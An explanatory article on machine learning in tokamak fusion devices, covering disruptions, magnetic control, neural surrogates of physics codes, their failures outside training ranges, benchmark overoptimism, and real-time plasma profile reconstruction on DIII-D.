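# Machine learning in tokamak fusion devices: diagnostics, forecasting, fault detection, real-time control and the safety risks

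## What does a tokamak have to control, and what is a disruption?

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields, and is one of the leading designs for a fusion power plant. Plasma is gas so hot that electrons have come loose from the atomic nuclei, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. If the plasma stays hot and dense enough for long enough, nuclei of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) fuse and release energy.

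Researchers use machine learning, software that learns from data, to read a tokamak's instruments, forecast what the plasma will do, find hardware faults and, in some experiments, control the magnets and heating directly. Much of this work aims to prevent disruptions. A disruption is a loss of confinement in which the plasma's heat and current escape within milliseconds. It mainly threatens the machine and its operating time, rather than people.

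### How the magnets hold the plasma

Large coils around the ring-shaped tube produce a magnetic field that runs the long way round. That field alone would let the plasma drift outward into the wall, so a tokamak also drives an electric current through the plasma, often millions of amperes, which adds a second field running the short way round the tube. Together, the two fields produce lines that wind around the ring like the stripes on a candy cane bent into a circle. These lines lie on surfaces nested one inside another. Heat moves quickly along a field line but slowly from one surface to the next, so the core can exceed 100 million degrees while the wall, a metre or two away, stays solid.

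The central solenoid, a coil in the hole of the ring, drives most of the current by forming a transformer with the plasma. Other coils, which run horizontally around the machine, position and shape the plasma. Designers stretch its cross-section vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better. But stretching also makes the plasma vertically unstable, so a small movement up or down grows unless a feedback loop corrects it in real time (Cruz, Moret and colleagues, 2014, *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization*).

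A single plasma run is called a shot, discharge or pulse. Operators energise the main magnets, let a little gas into the empty vessel and apply a voltage with the solenoid, which turns the gas into plasma and starts the current. The current ramps up, the heating comes on, and the plasma enters a steady phase called the flat-top, when most of the experiment takes place. Then everything ramps down. On most present machines the whole sequence lasts seconds. In *AI-accelerated fusion*, a lecture on machine learning for disruptions, Rea (2026) points out that ramp-downs can push a plasma closer to its stability limits, partly because the density falls slowly while the current that helps to hold the plasma is already dropping.

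With enough heating, the plasma can jump into high-confinement mode, or H-mode, in which turbulence near the edge dies down and heat leaks out more slowly. Researchers at the ASDEX tokamak near Munich first saw H-mode in February 1982, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026).

### The machines

Nearly all the evidence on machine learning in tokamaks comes from a handful of devices. JET, the Joint European Torus in England, was the largest tokamak in the world for most of its life and stopped running in 2023. MAST, on the same site, was a spherical tokamak, with a plasma shaped like a cored apple. DIII-D in San Diego is the main American testbed for plasma control. TCV in Lausanne is smaller, and its coils can make an unusually wide range of plasma shapes. In China, EAST in Hefei has superconducting magnets that suit it to long plasma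 pulses, J-TEXT in Wuhan is mid-sized, and HL-3 in Chengdu is newer and larger.

Much of the research is meant for two further machines, neither of which has made a plasma. ITER, an international project in southern France, is designed for a plasma current of 15 million amperes. Crews lowered the seventh of its nine main sections into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. According to 罗 (2026), in the Xinhua news agency report *全球最大"人造太阳"建造又有新进展*, the last two are due in the second quarter of 2027, after which workers will weld the ring shut. Assembly is running ahead of plan. ITER (2024) scheduled the start of research for 2034, full magnetic energy for 2036 and deuterium-tritium fuel for 2039.

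SPARC, which the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is far smaller and relies on stronger magnets. It is meant to get more energy out of fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma, which no tokamak has done. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog, that operation would start "in coming months". That probably means 2027, because in July the chief executive estimated that the machine was about 80 percent built and that construction would finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base.

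### From measurement to command

A diagnostic is an instrument that measures the plasma or the machine. The most basic are loops and coils of wire around the vessel, which measure the magnetic field and the total plasma current. Laser beams measure density along their path. Thomson scattering uses laser light scattered by electrons to measure their temperature and density at many points. The light emitted when an injected beam of atoms meets the plasma gives the temperature and rotation of the ions. A profile is a graph of one of these quantities from the centre of the plasma to its edge.

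The plasma control system is the set of real-time computers and software that reads the diagnostics and commands the actuators. The actuators are the voltages on the coils, the gas valves, the beams of fast neutral atoms that heat and spin the plasma, and the microwave sources, whose mirrors aim the heat at a chosen spot.

The control system has to infer the plasma's shape from the readings of magnetic sensors outside it, because no instrument measures the shape directly. This calculation is called equilibrium reconstruction. It starts from the condition that, in a plasma at rest, the outward push of the pressure balances the magnetic force on the current at every point. Many distributions of current satisfy that condition, so the code searches for one that also matches the latest sensor readings as closely as possible. The result is a map of the magnetic surfaces, including the outermost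 closed one, which is the plasma's edge. Sensors outside the plasma determine the edge well but the interior rather poorly, so the code may also use measurements from inside.

Next comes the correction. Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, set out the method that most tokamaks use. A machine typically has 10 to 20 shaping coils and at least as many shape quantities to control, such as the gaps between plasma and wall, and each coil affects several of them at once. Engineers therefore use a physics model to calculate a table of sensitivities $T$, which lists how far each shape quantity moves when each coil current changes slightly:

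$$\delta y = T\,\delta I$$

Here $\delta y$ is the change in shape and $\delta I$ the change in coil currents. If $e$ is the error, the wanted shape minus the reconstructed one, the controller runs the table in reverse:

$$\delta I = T^{+} e$$

$T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square table. The controller sends the result to the power supplies, the plasma moves, and the loop repeats with new measurements. In practice, engineers add weights so that the controller does not use huge currents to correct trivial errors, and they can include each coil's hardware limits as constraints.

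A separate, faster loop usually controls vertical position. It acts on the same plasma as the shape control loop, and the two can disturb each other. On NSTX-U, a spherical tokamak at Princeton, shape control made vertical control worse, and Wai and colleagues found that decoupling the two in the design fixed the problem.

### How fast the loop has to run

The quantities a tokamak has to control change at very different speeds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a framework for running learned models inside the DIII-D tokamak's control system. It gives timescales on the order of a millisecond for vertical displacement events, in which the plasma column slides up or down towards the wall, and more than a hundred milliseconds for the control of profiles. Some of its figures for individual signals and commands are below. Those for measurements are how often new processed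 data arrive, and those for actuators are how quickly a command can affect the plasma.

| Signal or command on DIII-D | Type | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Local fluctuations, from microwave emission | Measurement | 0.001 ms |
| Plasma shape, from equilibrium reconstruction | Measurement | under 1 ms |
| Electron temperature and density profiles | Measurement | 20 ms |
| Gas valves | Actuator | 1 ms |
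| Neutral beam power | Actuator | 10 ms |
| Aim of the microwave mirrors | Actuator | 100 ms |

The millisecond figure for vertical motion does not hold for every machine. Wai and colleagues give growth rates of 100 to 400 per second for DIII-D and 5 to 20 per second for ITER. At 100 per second, a displacement grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 10 milliseconds; at 5 per second, the same growth takes 200 milliseconds. A moving plasma induces currents in the metal vessel that oppose the motion, and these currents take longer to die away in a vessel as large and thick as ITER's. ITER's vertical control loop will therefore have more time to act than DIII-D's, though still far too little for a human operator.

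Control systems handle the range of timescales by running several processors at different rates. The DIII-D framework has a target cycle time of 5 to 50 milliseconds, which suits control of heating and plasma profiles. It sends requests to faster software, which calculates the exact hardware commands and can reject requests for beam power outside its configured limits.

### Instabilities

On some of the nested magnetic surfaces, a field line closes on itself after a few trips around the ring, and a small disturbance in the current there can reinforce itself. The field lines then break and reconnect into closed loops called magnetic islands, an instability known as a tearing mode. Heat crosses an island quickly, so the core cools and the pressure drops. Islands normally rotate with the plasma, but a growing island induces currents in the wall that drag on it and may slow it to a stop. It is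 then called a locked mode.

Edge-localised modes, or ELMs, occur in H-mode. Because the edge leaks so little heat, a steep pressure gradient builds up there until it collapses in a burst that sends heat and particles to the wall. The gradient then builds up again, and the cycle often repeats many times a second. An ELM seldom ends a shot, but in a large machine the repeated bursts would wear out wall components, so operators want plasmas in which ELMs are small or absent.

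Vertical displacement events are the third kind of problem, and they can come before a disruption or after it has begun. If position control fails while the plasma is still hot, the plasma's contact with the wall can trigger the loss of its heat. In other cases, the plasma loses its heat first and then drifts. *Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER* (2024) calls these hot and cold events, respectively.

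### A disruption, step by step

According to *Fragmentation Analysis of Cryogenic Pellets for Disruption Mitigation* (2022), a disruption usually starts when a technical subsystem fails or when the operators drive the plasma close to one of its limits, such as the maximum density. Many sequences of events can follow. For example, a flake of metal from the wall radiates heat away and cools the edge, the current profile changes, and a tearing mode starts to grow. These warning signs, called precursors, may last from a few milliseconds to a substantial fraction of a second. The various sequences generally end in a locked mode, according to *Locked mode disruptions in DIII-D and application to ITER* (2022).

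Then the magnetic surfaces break up. Field lines that each stayed on one surface now wander from the hot core to the wall, and heat streams out along them. This rapid loss of heat is called the thermal quench. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (Hamilton, Chacón and colleagues, 2025) gives a projection for ITER in which the temperature falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in about one millisecond.

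The estimate of a millisecond for the thermal quench is disputed. The study of locked modes on DIII-D attributes the heat loss to a kind of tearing mode whose growth depends on how quickly magnetic fields penetrate the vessel wall. Fields penetrate ITER's wall slowly, so its thermal quench might last much longer and the machine might be easier to protect. Hamilton and colleagues doubt the earlier simulations that gave a figure of about 100 milliseconds, which assumed a low-pressure plasma and let heat cross the magnetic field more easily than is realistic. ITER's designers can hardly rely on the longer estimate before the machine has run.

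The plasma is now cold but still carries its current. A plasma's electrical resistance rises as it cools, in proportion to $T_e^{-3/2}$, where $T_e$ is the electron temperature, so a thousandfold fall in temperature raises the resistance about thirty-thousandfold. The current therefore decays, a stage called the current quench. For ITER, the acceptable duration is 50 to 150 milliseconds. A faster quench induces currents in the surrounding metal that produce excessive forces. If the quench is slower, too much of the plasma's own current can pass through the vessel.

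A disruption may end with a beam of runaway electrons. The changing magnetic field and the high resistance produce a strong electric field along the ring. Collisions slow fast electrons less than slow ones, so electrons that are already fast enough keep accelerating, almost to the speed of light. They knock other electrons up to speed, and those do the same, so the number of runaway electrons grows exponentially. The resulting beam can carry several million amperes and melt a hole in the wall where it strikes.

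Rea lists three possible responses to a disruption: accept the damage, reduce it, or steer the plasma away from the disruption in time. To reduce the damage, ITER's planned system will fire shattered pellets of frozen neon and deuterium into the plasma, so that the heat leaves as light spread over the whole wall. However, Hamilton and colleagues explain that impurities such as neon also keep the plasma very cold, which makes runaway electrons more likely. Reducing the damage and avoiding the disruption both require a warning. Rea notes that no model built from first principles captures the whole chain of events before a disruption, so researchers try to learn the warning signs from past shots.

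### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of inputs $x$, for instance the current, density and magnetic readings at one instant, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes

$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

where the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are the adjustable numbers and $\phi$ is some simple bend, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The output $h$ of one layer is the input of the next. With enough layers and weights the formula can approximate very complicated relationships. Once the weights are set, running it takes only multiplication and addition, so a small network can answer in well under a millisecond.

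Supervised training sets a network's weights using examples with known answers. For a disruption predictor, an example might be the measurements at one moment of an old shot, labeled with whether a disruption followed soon after. A training program compares the network's output with the label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times. Researchers then test the network on shots they held back. Some machines have plenty of old shots. The data library that Rea's group maintains covers about 75,000 from DIII-D, 40,000 from EAST and 10,000 from MAST.

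Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The network acts as a controller, or policy, that receives measurements and issues commands. After each step it gets a numerical reward, which might be higher the closer the plasma is to the requested shape. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over a whole run. Early in training the commands are close to random and would ruin many shots on a real tokamak, so researchers train the controller in a simulator before moving it to the machine.

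Both methods depend on the data or simulator behind them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In a tokamak it can come from a replaced sensor, a new wall material, a more ambitious kind of plasma or a different machine. The network still returns a number in such cases, and the number itself may not show that anything is wrong. Rea's example is a model for designing safe ramp-downs, developed with roughly 400 shots on TCV. It worked there, even for a plasma slightly outside its training data. But TCV has a carbon wall, and Rea says the biggest thing the work left out was tungsten, which is a major difficulty for ramp-downs on high-performance machines.

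## Why use learned models instead of physics simulations, and what is lost?

The main reason to use learned models is speed. Physicists know most of the equations that govern a tokamak plasma, but solving them takes far longer than the plasma takes to change. Some learned models are surrogates, trained to reproduce the output of a slower physics code. Others learn directly from data on past shots. Both kinds can produce a result in a fraction of a second, but the result is reliable only for conditions similar to those in the training data.

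### Why the physics codes are too slow

Magnetohydrodynamic codes treat the plasma as an electrically conducting fluid, which works well for large instabilities such as tearing modes and ELMs. Gyrokinetic codes simulate turbulence, the small swirls that carry much of the heat out of the core. They calculate the number of particles at each position and speed, and reduce the computation by averaging over the tight circles that particles make around field lines. Both kinds of code divide space into a fine grid and use very short time steps, because longer steps would make the calculation unstable or miss the fastest motions. Simulating a single shot can take millions of steps.

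Physics simulations can take a lot of computing time. For *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), Gopakumar, Pamela and colleagues ran JOREK, a magnetohydrodynamic code, on a simplified problem in which blobs of plasma drift across a two-dimensional square one metre wide, with all magnetic fields and currents set to zero. Each run covered 0.3 milliseconds of plasma in 2,000 steps and took about 350 core hours, or roughly seven hours on 48 processor cores. At that rate, a two-second shot would take more than two million core hours, and a realistic three-dimensional calculation would take far more.

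Operators need answers much sooner. *Technical Aspects of Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)* (2025) describes a simulator for planning and control, with a target of simulating a full shot in about one minute. That leaves time between shots to check a change to the control system, adjust it and check again. During a shot, the limit is milliseconds or less, according to *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (Agnello, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

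### How to build a surrogate

Engineers train a network to approximate any simulation code in much the same way. They choose the inputs and a range for each, run the code at many points within those ranges, fit the network to the results, and test it on runs they didn't use for fitting.

Turbulence calculations are a good candidate for replacement by a learned model. A program that simulates a whole shot divides the plasma into nested layers and calculates how much heat and how many particles leak outward from each layer at each time step, so it repeats nearly the same turbulence calculation a huge number of times. One code for this calculation, QuaLiKiz, is itself a simplified gyrokinetic model. It finds which small ripples in the plasma would grow and estimates the heat they would carry, without simulating the full turbulence.

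*Real-time capable first principle based modelling of tokamak turbulent transport* (2015) describes an early surrogate for QuaLiKiz, with five inputs and a simplified treatment of the electrons. It was about 100,000 times faster than QuaLiKiz. In *Fast modelling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks* (2019), van de Plassche extended the idea with a database of 300 million QuaLiKiz calculations, producing a network called QLKNN. Turbulence stays weak until the temperature gradient passes a critical value, and then heat loss climbs steeply. An ordinary smooth fit would blur this abrupt change, so QLKNN's training method explicitly accounted for it.

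The test replaced QuaLiKiz with QLKNN in larger simulations of three JET shots. The predicted temperature and density profiles differed from QuaLiKiz's by roughly 1 to 15 percent, and the calculation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. These percentages don't measure error relative to the real plasma, and even a perfect copy of QuaLiKiz would reproduce its errors.

Sampling gets harder as inputs are added. Seven values for each input give about 280 million combinations with ten inputs and 4.7 trillion with fifteen. Ho, Citrin and Bourdelle (2021) wanted fifteen inputs for the network in *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data*, so they sampled around conditions that JET had produced. This avoids wasting computer time on plasmas that would never occur, but it makes the network more specific to JET.

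Their whole simulation ran only 60 to 100 times faster, because the other physics modules had become the bottleneck. If turbulence takes a share $f$ of the original running time and the surrogate speeds up that part by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

For very large $s$ this approaches $1/(1-f)$. An overall speedup of 60 to 100 times therefore means that everything except turbulence took 1 to 2 percent of the original time, and improving the network could not reduce that time.

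### A surrogate for whole maps of the plasma

QLKNN returns a few numbers for each layer. Gopakumar and colleagues wanted complete maps of density, temperature and electric potential, and how those maps change over time. They used a Fourier neural operator, a network whose layers work partly on waves instead of individual grid points. Leaving out a term for the grid coordinates, each layer computes

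$$y = \sigma\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(R\,\mathcal{F}(x)) + Wx + b\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits the map $x$ into waves of different lengths. The learned weights $R$ adjust the longer waves and discard the shortest, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ combines the remaining waves back into a map. The weights $W$ act on each point separately, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the same kind of simple nonlinear function as in an ordinary network.

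For the hardest version of the blob problem, the team ran JOREK 2,000 times. They varied the number of blobs from one to ten and their width from 2 to 10 centimetres, along with their position, density and temperature. Training the network on 1,500 of these runs took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. The network takes ten snapshots and predicts the next five, then uses its own predictions as input to predict the following five, up to 75 microseconds into the run.

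The mean squared error was about $1.3\times10^{-4}$ on a scale from −1 to 1, or a typical error of 0.6 percent of the range. This average makes the network look somewhat more accurate than it is, because much of the square is nearly empty background. Errors grew each time the network reused its own output, and discarding the short waves smoothed away fine detail.

The learned model makes a prediction in 0.03 seconds, which Gopakumar and colleagues report is about a million times faster than the physics simulation JOREK. But 0.03 seconds is still several hundred times longer than the plasma takes to go through the same changes.

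### What happens outside the training range

A small example shows how a good fit can go wrong. Suppose an engineer does not know the $T^{-3/2}$ law for a plasma's electrical resistance and has only a slow code that calculates the resistance. The engineer runs it at 10, 15 and 20 million degrees and draws the one quadratic curve that passes through all three results:

$$r(t) = 1 - 0.911\,(t-1) + 0.530\,(t-1)(t-1.5)$$

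Here $t$ is the temperature in tens of millions of degrees, and the resistance at 10 million degrees counts as 1.

| Temperature (million degrees) | True resistance | Fitted resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 17.5 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 2.24 |

Between 10 and 20 million degrees, the fitted curve is never off by more than 4 percent, so it would pass any test on held-out data from that range. At 40 million degrees, it is about 18 times too high and wrongly shows resistance rising with temperature. A neural network built from straight-line segments would fail differently, because its output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. If it matched the true curve's height and slope at 20 million degrees, it would predict negative resistance above about 33 million.

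The Fourier network failed in much the same way. Gopakumar and colleagues tested it on 13 blobs with twice the maximum density and 1.5 times the maximum width in the training data. Its predictions were roughly right at first but then stopped matching the plasma's evolution.

More training data may not help if it all comes from the same narrow range of conditions. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, trained networks to imitate a physics simulator of EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China. With narrow training data, increasing the simulated runs from 500 to 5,000 cut the error (in normalised units) from 0.345 to 0.135 under familiar conditions but raised it from 0.960 to 1.060 under unfamiliar ones. When the training runs varied both the plasma's properties and the requested current, the average error across all test conditions fell from 0.528 to 0.381. The networks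 trained on varied plasma properties also received those properties as an extra input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wider data.

Checking each input separately may not reveal a distribution shift. With fifteen inputs, each may be within its own limits while the combination is unlike anything in the database.

### When uncertainty estimates help

One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks on the same problem, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and see how far they disagree. For $M$ networks with outputs $f_m(x)$ and average $\bar f(x)$, the spread is

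$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2}$$

Within the range of their training data, a group of networks gives similar predictions because the data constrain them all. Outside that range their predictions can diverge, so a large spread is a sign that they may be unreliable. The spread also shows where more simulations would be most useful, and *Efficient training sets for surrogate models of tokamak turbulence* (2023) uses groups of networks for this purpose. According to Gopakumar and colleagues, choosing simulations this way has reduced the data needed for one turbulence surrogate by a factor of 20.

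But models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a second engineer fits a quadratic to the same resistance code, using runs at 11, 15 and 19 million degrees. At 40 million degrees, the second curve gives 2.15 and the first gives 2.24, a difference of only 4 percent, but the true value is 0.13. The curves agree because both engineers assumed a quadratic. Networks with the same design and similar data can also share assumptions, though these are harder to see. If every training run had a temperature gradient below the critical value, all the networks might predict weak turbulence above it too, with high confidence.

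Agnello and colleagues warn that many models make predictions outside their valid range with "a false degree of confidence". Disagreement between surrogates also cannot reveal an effect that the original code leaves out, because none of the surrogates contains any information about that effect.

*Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (2026) adds a different check. An inverse procedure infers the machine settings from a simulated plasma, and the surrogate then predicts the plasma again from those settings. A mismatch between the two plasmas exposes an inconsistency, but passing the check shows only that the surrogate agrees with the simulation code.

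### How large are the speed-ups really?

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids, including plasmas. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 (79 percent) made an unfair comparison. Some compared a rough learned answer with a very accurate conventional one, even though the conventional solver would also run faster on a coarser grid. Others chose a conventional method that was slow for the problem.

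McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional solvers, which outperformed the learned models in seven. In one of the other three, from the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, the network's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7.

Their list includes *Fourier Neural Operator for Plasma Modelling* (2023), an earlier version of the blob study. They object that it compared the network with JOREK at full accuracy, and they suspect that JOREK's time-stepping method is inefficient for this kind of problem. The factor of a million is therefore a poor guide to the speedup over a faster, less accurate physics code. It also leaves out the computing time needed to produce the training data. In the later study, 2,000 runs at 350 core hours each took 700,000 core hours, so the network saves computing time only if it replaces more than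 2,000 further runs.

Supporters of surrogates can reply that a control system has a deadline, and that it matters little whether a physics code is a thousand or a million times too slow to meet it. This is a reasonable defence of QLKNN, which replaces a calculation that physicists had already greatly simplified. McGreivy and Hakim's review also excluded surrogates that predict only overall quantities, so its 79 percent figure may not apply to such networks.

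Some physics-based models are also fast enough for control. The shape controllers on most tokamaks use a simplified physics model in real time, and RAPTOR, one of the simulators that van de Plassche combined with QLKNN, is a physics-based program designed for control. The useful comparison is therefore between a surrogate and the best conventional model that meets the same deadline.

### Combining a network with physics: the TCV ramp-downs

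Another option is to keep the equations physicists trust and let networks fill in the parts theory predicts poorly. Wang, Pau and colleagues did this in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) for the ramp-down, when many quantities change quickly and the plasma often drops out of H-mode. The risk to the machine grows with the plasma's current and stored energy. In one type of high-performance plasma at JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20 to 50 percent.

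The core of the model is an energy balance:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_E} + P_{\text{ohm}} - P_{\text{rad}} + P_{\text{heat}}$$

$W$ is the energy stored in the plasma, and $\tau_E$ is the confinement time, a measure of how slowly that energy leaks out. $P_{\text{ohm}}$ is the heating from the plasma's own current, $P_{\text{rad}}$ is the power lost as light, and $P_{\text{heat}}$ is the heating from the beams and microwaves. Neural networks help calculate $P_{\text{ohm}}$ and $P_{\text{rad}}$. The confinement time comes from a type of formula that fusion researchers have long used, with coefficients fitted to TCV data, and a network can multiply the result by anything from 0.75 to 1.25. That range limits the network's correction even in an unfamiliar plasma, though the formula itself may still be wrong there. A similar equation tracks the number of particles, and another network estimates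 how fast a vertical movement of the plasma would grow.

The hybrid structure reduced the amount of data the model needed. In *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* (Chu, 2025), Wang said that a network alone would have required "an ungodly amount of data". The hybrid was trained on 311 ramp-downs and validated on another 131. Only five ramp-downs in the database were close to the high-performance conditions of interest, and all five were incomplete. In validation, most predictions of the main quantities were within tens of percent, but the worst 5 percent could be far off.

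The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor. This speed made it practical to design a schedule for the current, shape and beam power with reinforcement learning. The reward favoured a quick drop in current and energy. It penalised any schedule with more than a 5 percent chance of crossing a limit, such as the maximum density, when the starting conditions and the plasma's behaviour varied at random. The researchers programmed the finished schedule into TCV before each shot, so no network controlled the plasma in real time.

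The team had nine test shots. Two earlier reference shots with the old schedule had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4 kilojoules. The first new schedule brought the plasma down to the targets of 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kilojoules before it disrupted. Position control was poor, however, and the team used the next two shots to track down a problem in old software. The fourth shot ended in a vertical displacement event. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster. The team added random gap errors to the training, and the remaining five shots all ended at low current and energy.

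The last two of those shots tested extrapolation by running at 170,000 amperes instead of 140,000. TCV had no ramp-down data for such a plasma. In one shot, the measurements mostly stayed within the model's predicted range. In the other, a heating beam lost power and a tearing mode was already present, neither of which the model allowed for. The measurements deviated further from the predictions, but the plasma did not disrupt.

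The reduction in stored energy at the end of the shot was statistically significant. The reduction in current was significant only without the two debugging shots, and Wang and colleagues urge caution about both results because the samples are small. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. If so, the fast simulator contributed more than the reinforcement learning. For SPARC or ITER, they want the model to include tearing modes and the build-up of impurities, which have caused many disruptions at JET.

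### Models of the whole machine

A world model predicts what many of a machine's instruments will read in response to any series of commands. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (Steiner, Jalalvand and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about 8,600 DIII-D shots from 2018 to 2026. IGNITE converts each 50 milliseconds of measurements into a set of discrete codes, much as a language model splits text into tokens. It predicts the codes for the next 50 milliseconds from one second of codes and the planned actuator commands, then adds the predicted codes to its input and repeats until the end of the shot.

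The published evidence is thin so far. Steiner and colleagues show the output for a single validation shot, in which IGNITE followed the general course of the signals but reproduced fine, high-frequency structure poorly. When trained on 1,000 shots, the network largely memorised its data; training on the full set gave better results on new shots. They leave checking the predictions against physics to future work.

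The choice of data also limits what IGNITE could be used for. The team removed disrupted shots in which the current had departed too far from the plan, so the model had little chance to learn how such shots fail. It also averages the actuator commands over 50-millisecond intervals, while a vertical displacement on DIII-D can develop in a few milliseconds. In its present form, IGNITE is better suited to planning experiments than to predicting disruptions or handling fast control.

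Other machines have more limited versions. Steiner and colleagues describe TokaMind, which forecasts signals on MAST up to 100 milliseconds ahead, and PanoMHD, which forecasts the next 50 milliseconds on the Korean tokamak KSTAR. *Machine learning prediction of plasma behavior from discharge configurations on WEST* (2026) presents a model that predicts how a plasma in WEST, a French tokamak, will respond to the settings planned for a shot. Using this model after a major hardware change or on a different tokamak is still an unsolved problem.

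Accurate forecasts do not guarantee a good simulator for designing controllers. Shi and colleagues trained controllers inside their learned models of EXL-50U and then tested them in the original physics simulator. The model with the lowest prediction error, 0.381, produced a controller that lasted for 90.5 percent of the planned time on average, while a model with an error of 0.708 produced one that lasted for 99 percent. They tested only one controller of each kind, under six conditions, so the ranking may be partly luck. But a controller can steer the plasma into states that are rare in the recorded data, and a low average error is weak evidence that the model is accurate there.

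Strictly, a digital twin is a model of one particular machine that keeps updating itself with that machine's measurements, but researchers often use the term more loosely. The first blob study applied it to a network that forecasts camera images from MAST. The later version takes 6 milliseconds to predict the next 12 milliseconds of images, fast enough to keep up with a live plasma. However, the team tested it on recordings. It also has no information about the actuator commands, so it cannot predict the effect of changing them.

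According to the Max-Planck-Institut für Plasmaphysik's *Digital Twins in Fusion*, digital twins could become important for operating future power plants. Chu reports that Wang's group is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to apply the ramp-down model and similar tools, but no one can check these tools' predictions on SPARC yet because it has not produced a plasma.

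## How does machine learning read the plasma, and what happens when sensors fail?

A control system needs an estimate of the plasma's current state to correct it, but the instruments often supply only part of that information. Some are too slow, some fail during a shot, and some may not survive in a power plant. Researchers use machine learning models to produce temperature and density profiles fast enough for control, to estimate one diagnostic's readings from those of others, and to find the shape of the magnetic surfaces without magnetic sensors. These estimates can keep a shot running after an instrument fails, but they can also hide the failure, because a network gives a complete and plausible answer even when some of its inputs are wrong.

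### Temperature and density profiles in real time

On DIII-D, a program called CAKE automatically calculates the plasma's profiles from magnetic readings and measurements from inside the plasma. It repeatedly runs an equilibrium code and a simulation of the heating beams until their results are consistent, which takes minutes to hours for a single moment of a shot.

*Machine learning-based real-time kinetic profile reconstruction in DIII-D* (Shousha, 2023) presents a network, RTCAKENN, that imitates CAKE. Its inputs include the plasma current, eight points on the plasma's edge, a first estimate of the pressure from the magnetic reconstruction, and the latest data from the internal diagnostics. It returns seven profiles: pressure, current density, the twist of the field lines, electron temperature, electron density, ion temperature and ion rotation. Ten networks run on the same inputs, and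 the software averages their outputs. The whole calculation takes about 7.7 milliseconds, well within the 20-millisecond cycle of the processor it runs on.

The training data were CAKE's results for 18,959 moments in 696 shots. For 1,334 other moments, RTCAKENN's profiles had an average correlation of 0.972 with CAKE's, and the typical error was around 5 percent for everything except rotation. CAKE is an imperfect reference because its rotation profiles occasionally have ripples caused by the curve fitting rather than the plasma.

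Shousha also prepared the network for missing data by replacing the Thomson scattering data (electron temperature and density) or the ion data with zeros or random values in a tenth of the training examples. The network therefore had to learn to rely on the remaining inputs. This can work because the quantities are related. For example, pressure depends on density and temperature, so the total pressure and the ion temperature together limit what the electron temperature and density can be.

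RTCAKENN's first use on a real plasma, in shot 195928, unintentionally tested how it handles bad data. A software bug assigned the same position in the plasma to every Thomson measurement, so the network received flat lines instead of profiles. RTCAKENN rejects readings that are zero or far out of range, but those checks did not catch this error. The output profiles still looked physically reasonable. At two moments with missing data that Shousha examined, the electron profiles were off by about 13 and 15 percent on average.

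Shousha counts this as robustness, which is fair for plasma control, but an operator who saw only the output would not have known that an important diagnostic was supplying nonsense data. The handling of old data carries a similar risk. When a diagnostic stops delivering valid readings, RTCAKENN keeps using the last valid ones, for the rest of the shot if necessary. Shousha argues that real data from earlier in the shot are usually closer to the truth than zeros. That is likely in a steady plasma, but if the plasma is deteriorating, the old readings describe an earlier, healthier state.

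Shousha, Steiner and colleagues report in *Rapid, Robust, Real-Time AI-Based Plasma Equilibrium Profile Reconstruction and Control on DIII-D* that a later version takes less than 4 milliseconds and has run by default in more than 100 shots. When they deliberately withheld diagnostics, the profiles stayed within the error bars of the slower offline tools. The network still received the total pressure from the magnetic reconstruction, so the test does not show how it would perform without that too. Two controllers that use the profiles were then awaiting their first experiment, scheduled for April 2025.

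Other software on DIII-D already uses RTCAKENN's output. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (2026) describes a second network that uses RTCAKENN's electron temperature and density to predict where microwaves will heat the plasma. Errors in RTCAKENN's output can therefore cause errors in the second network's predictions.

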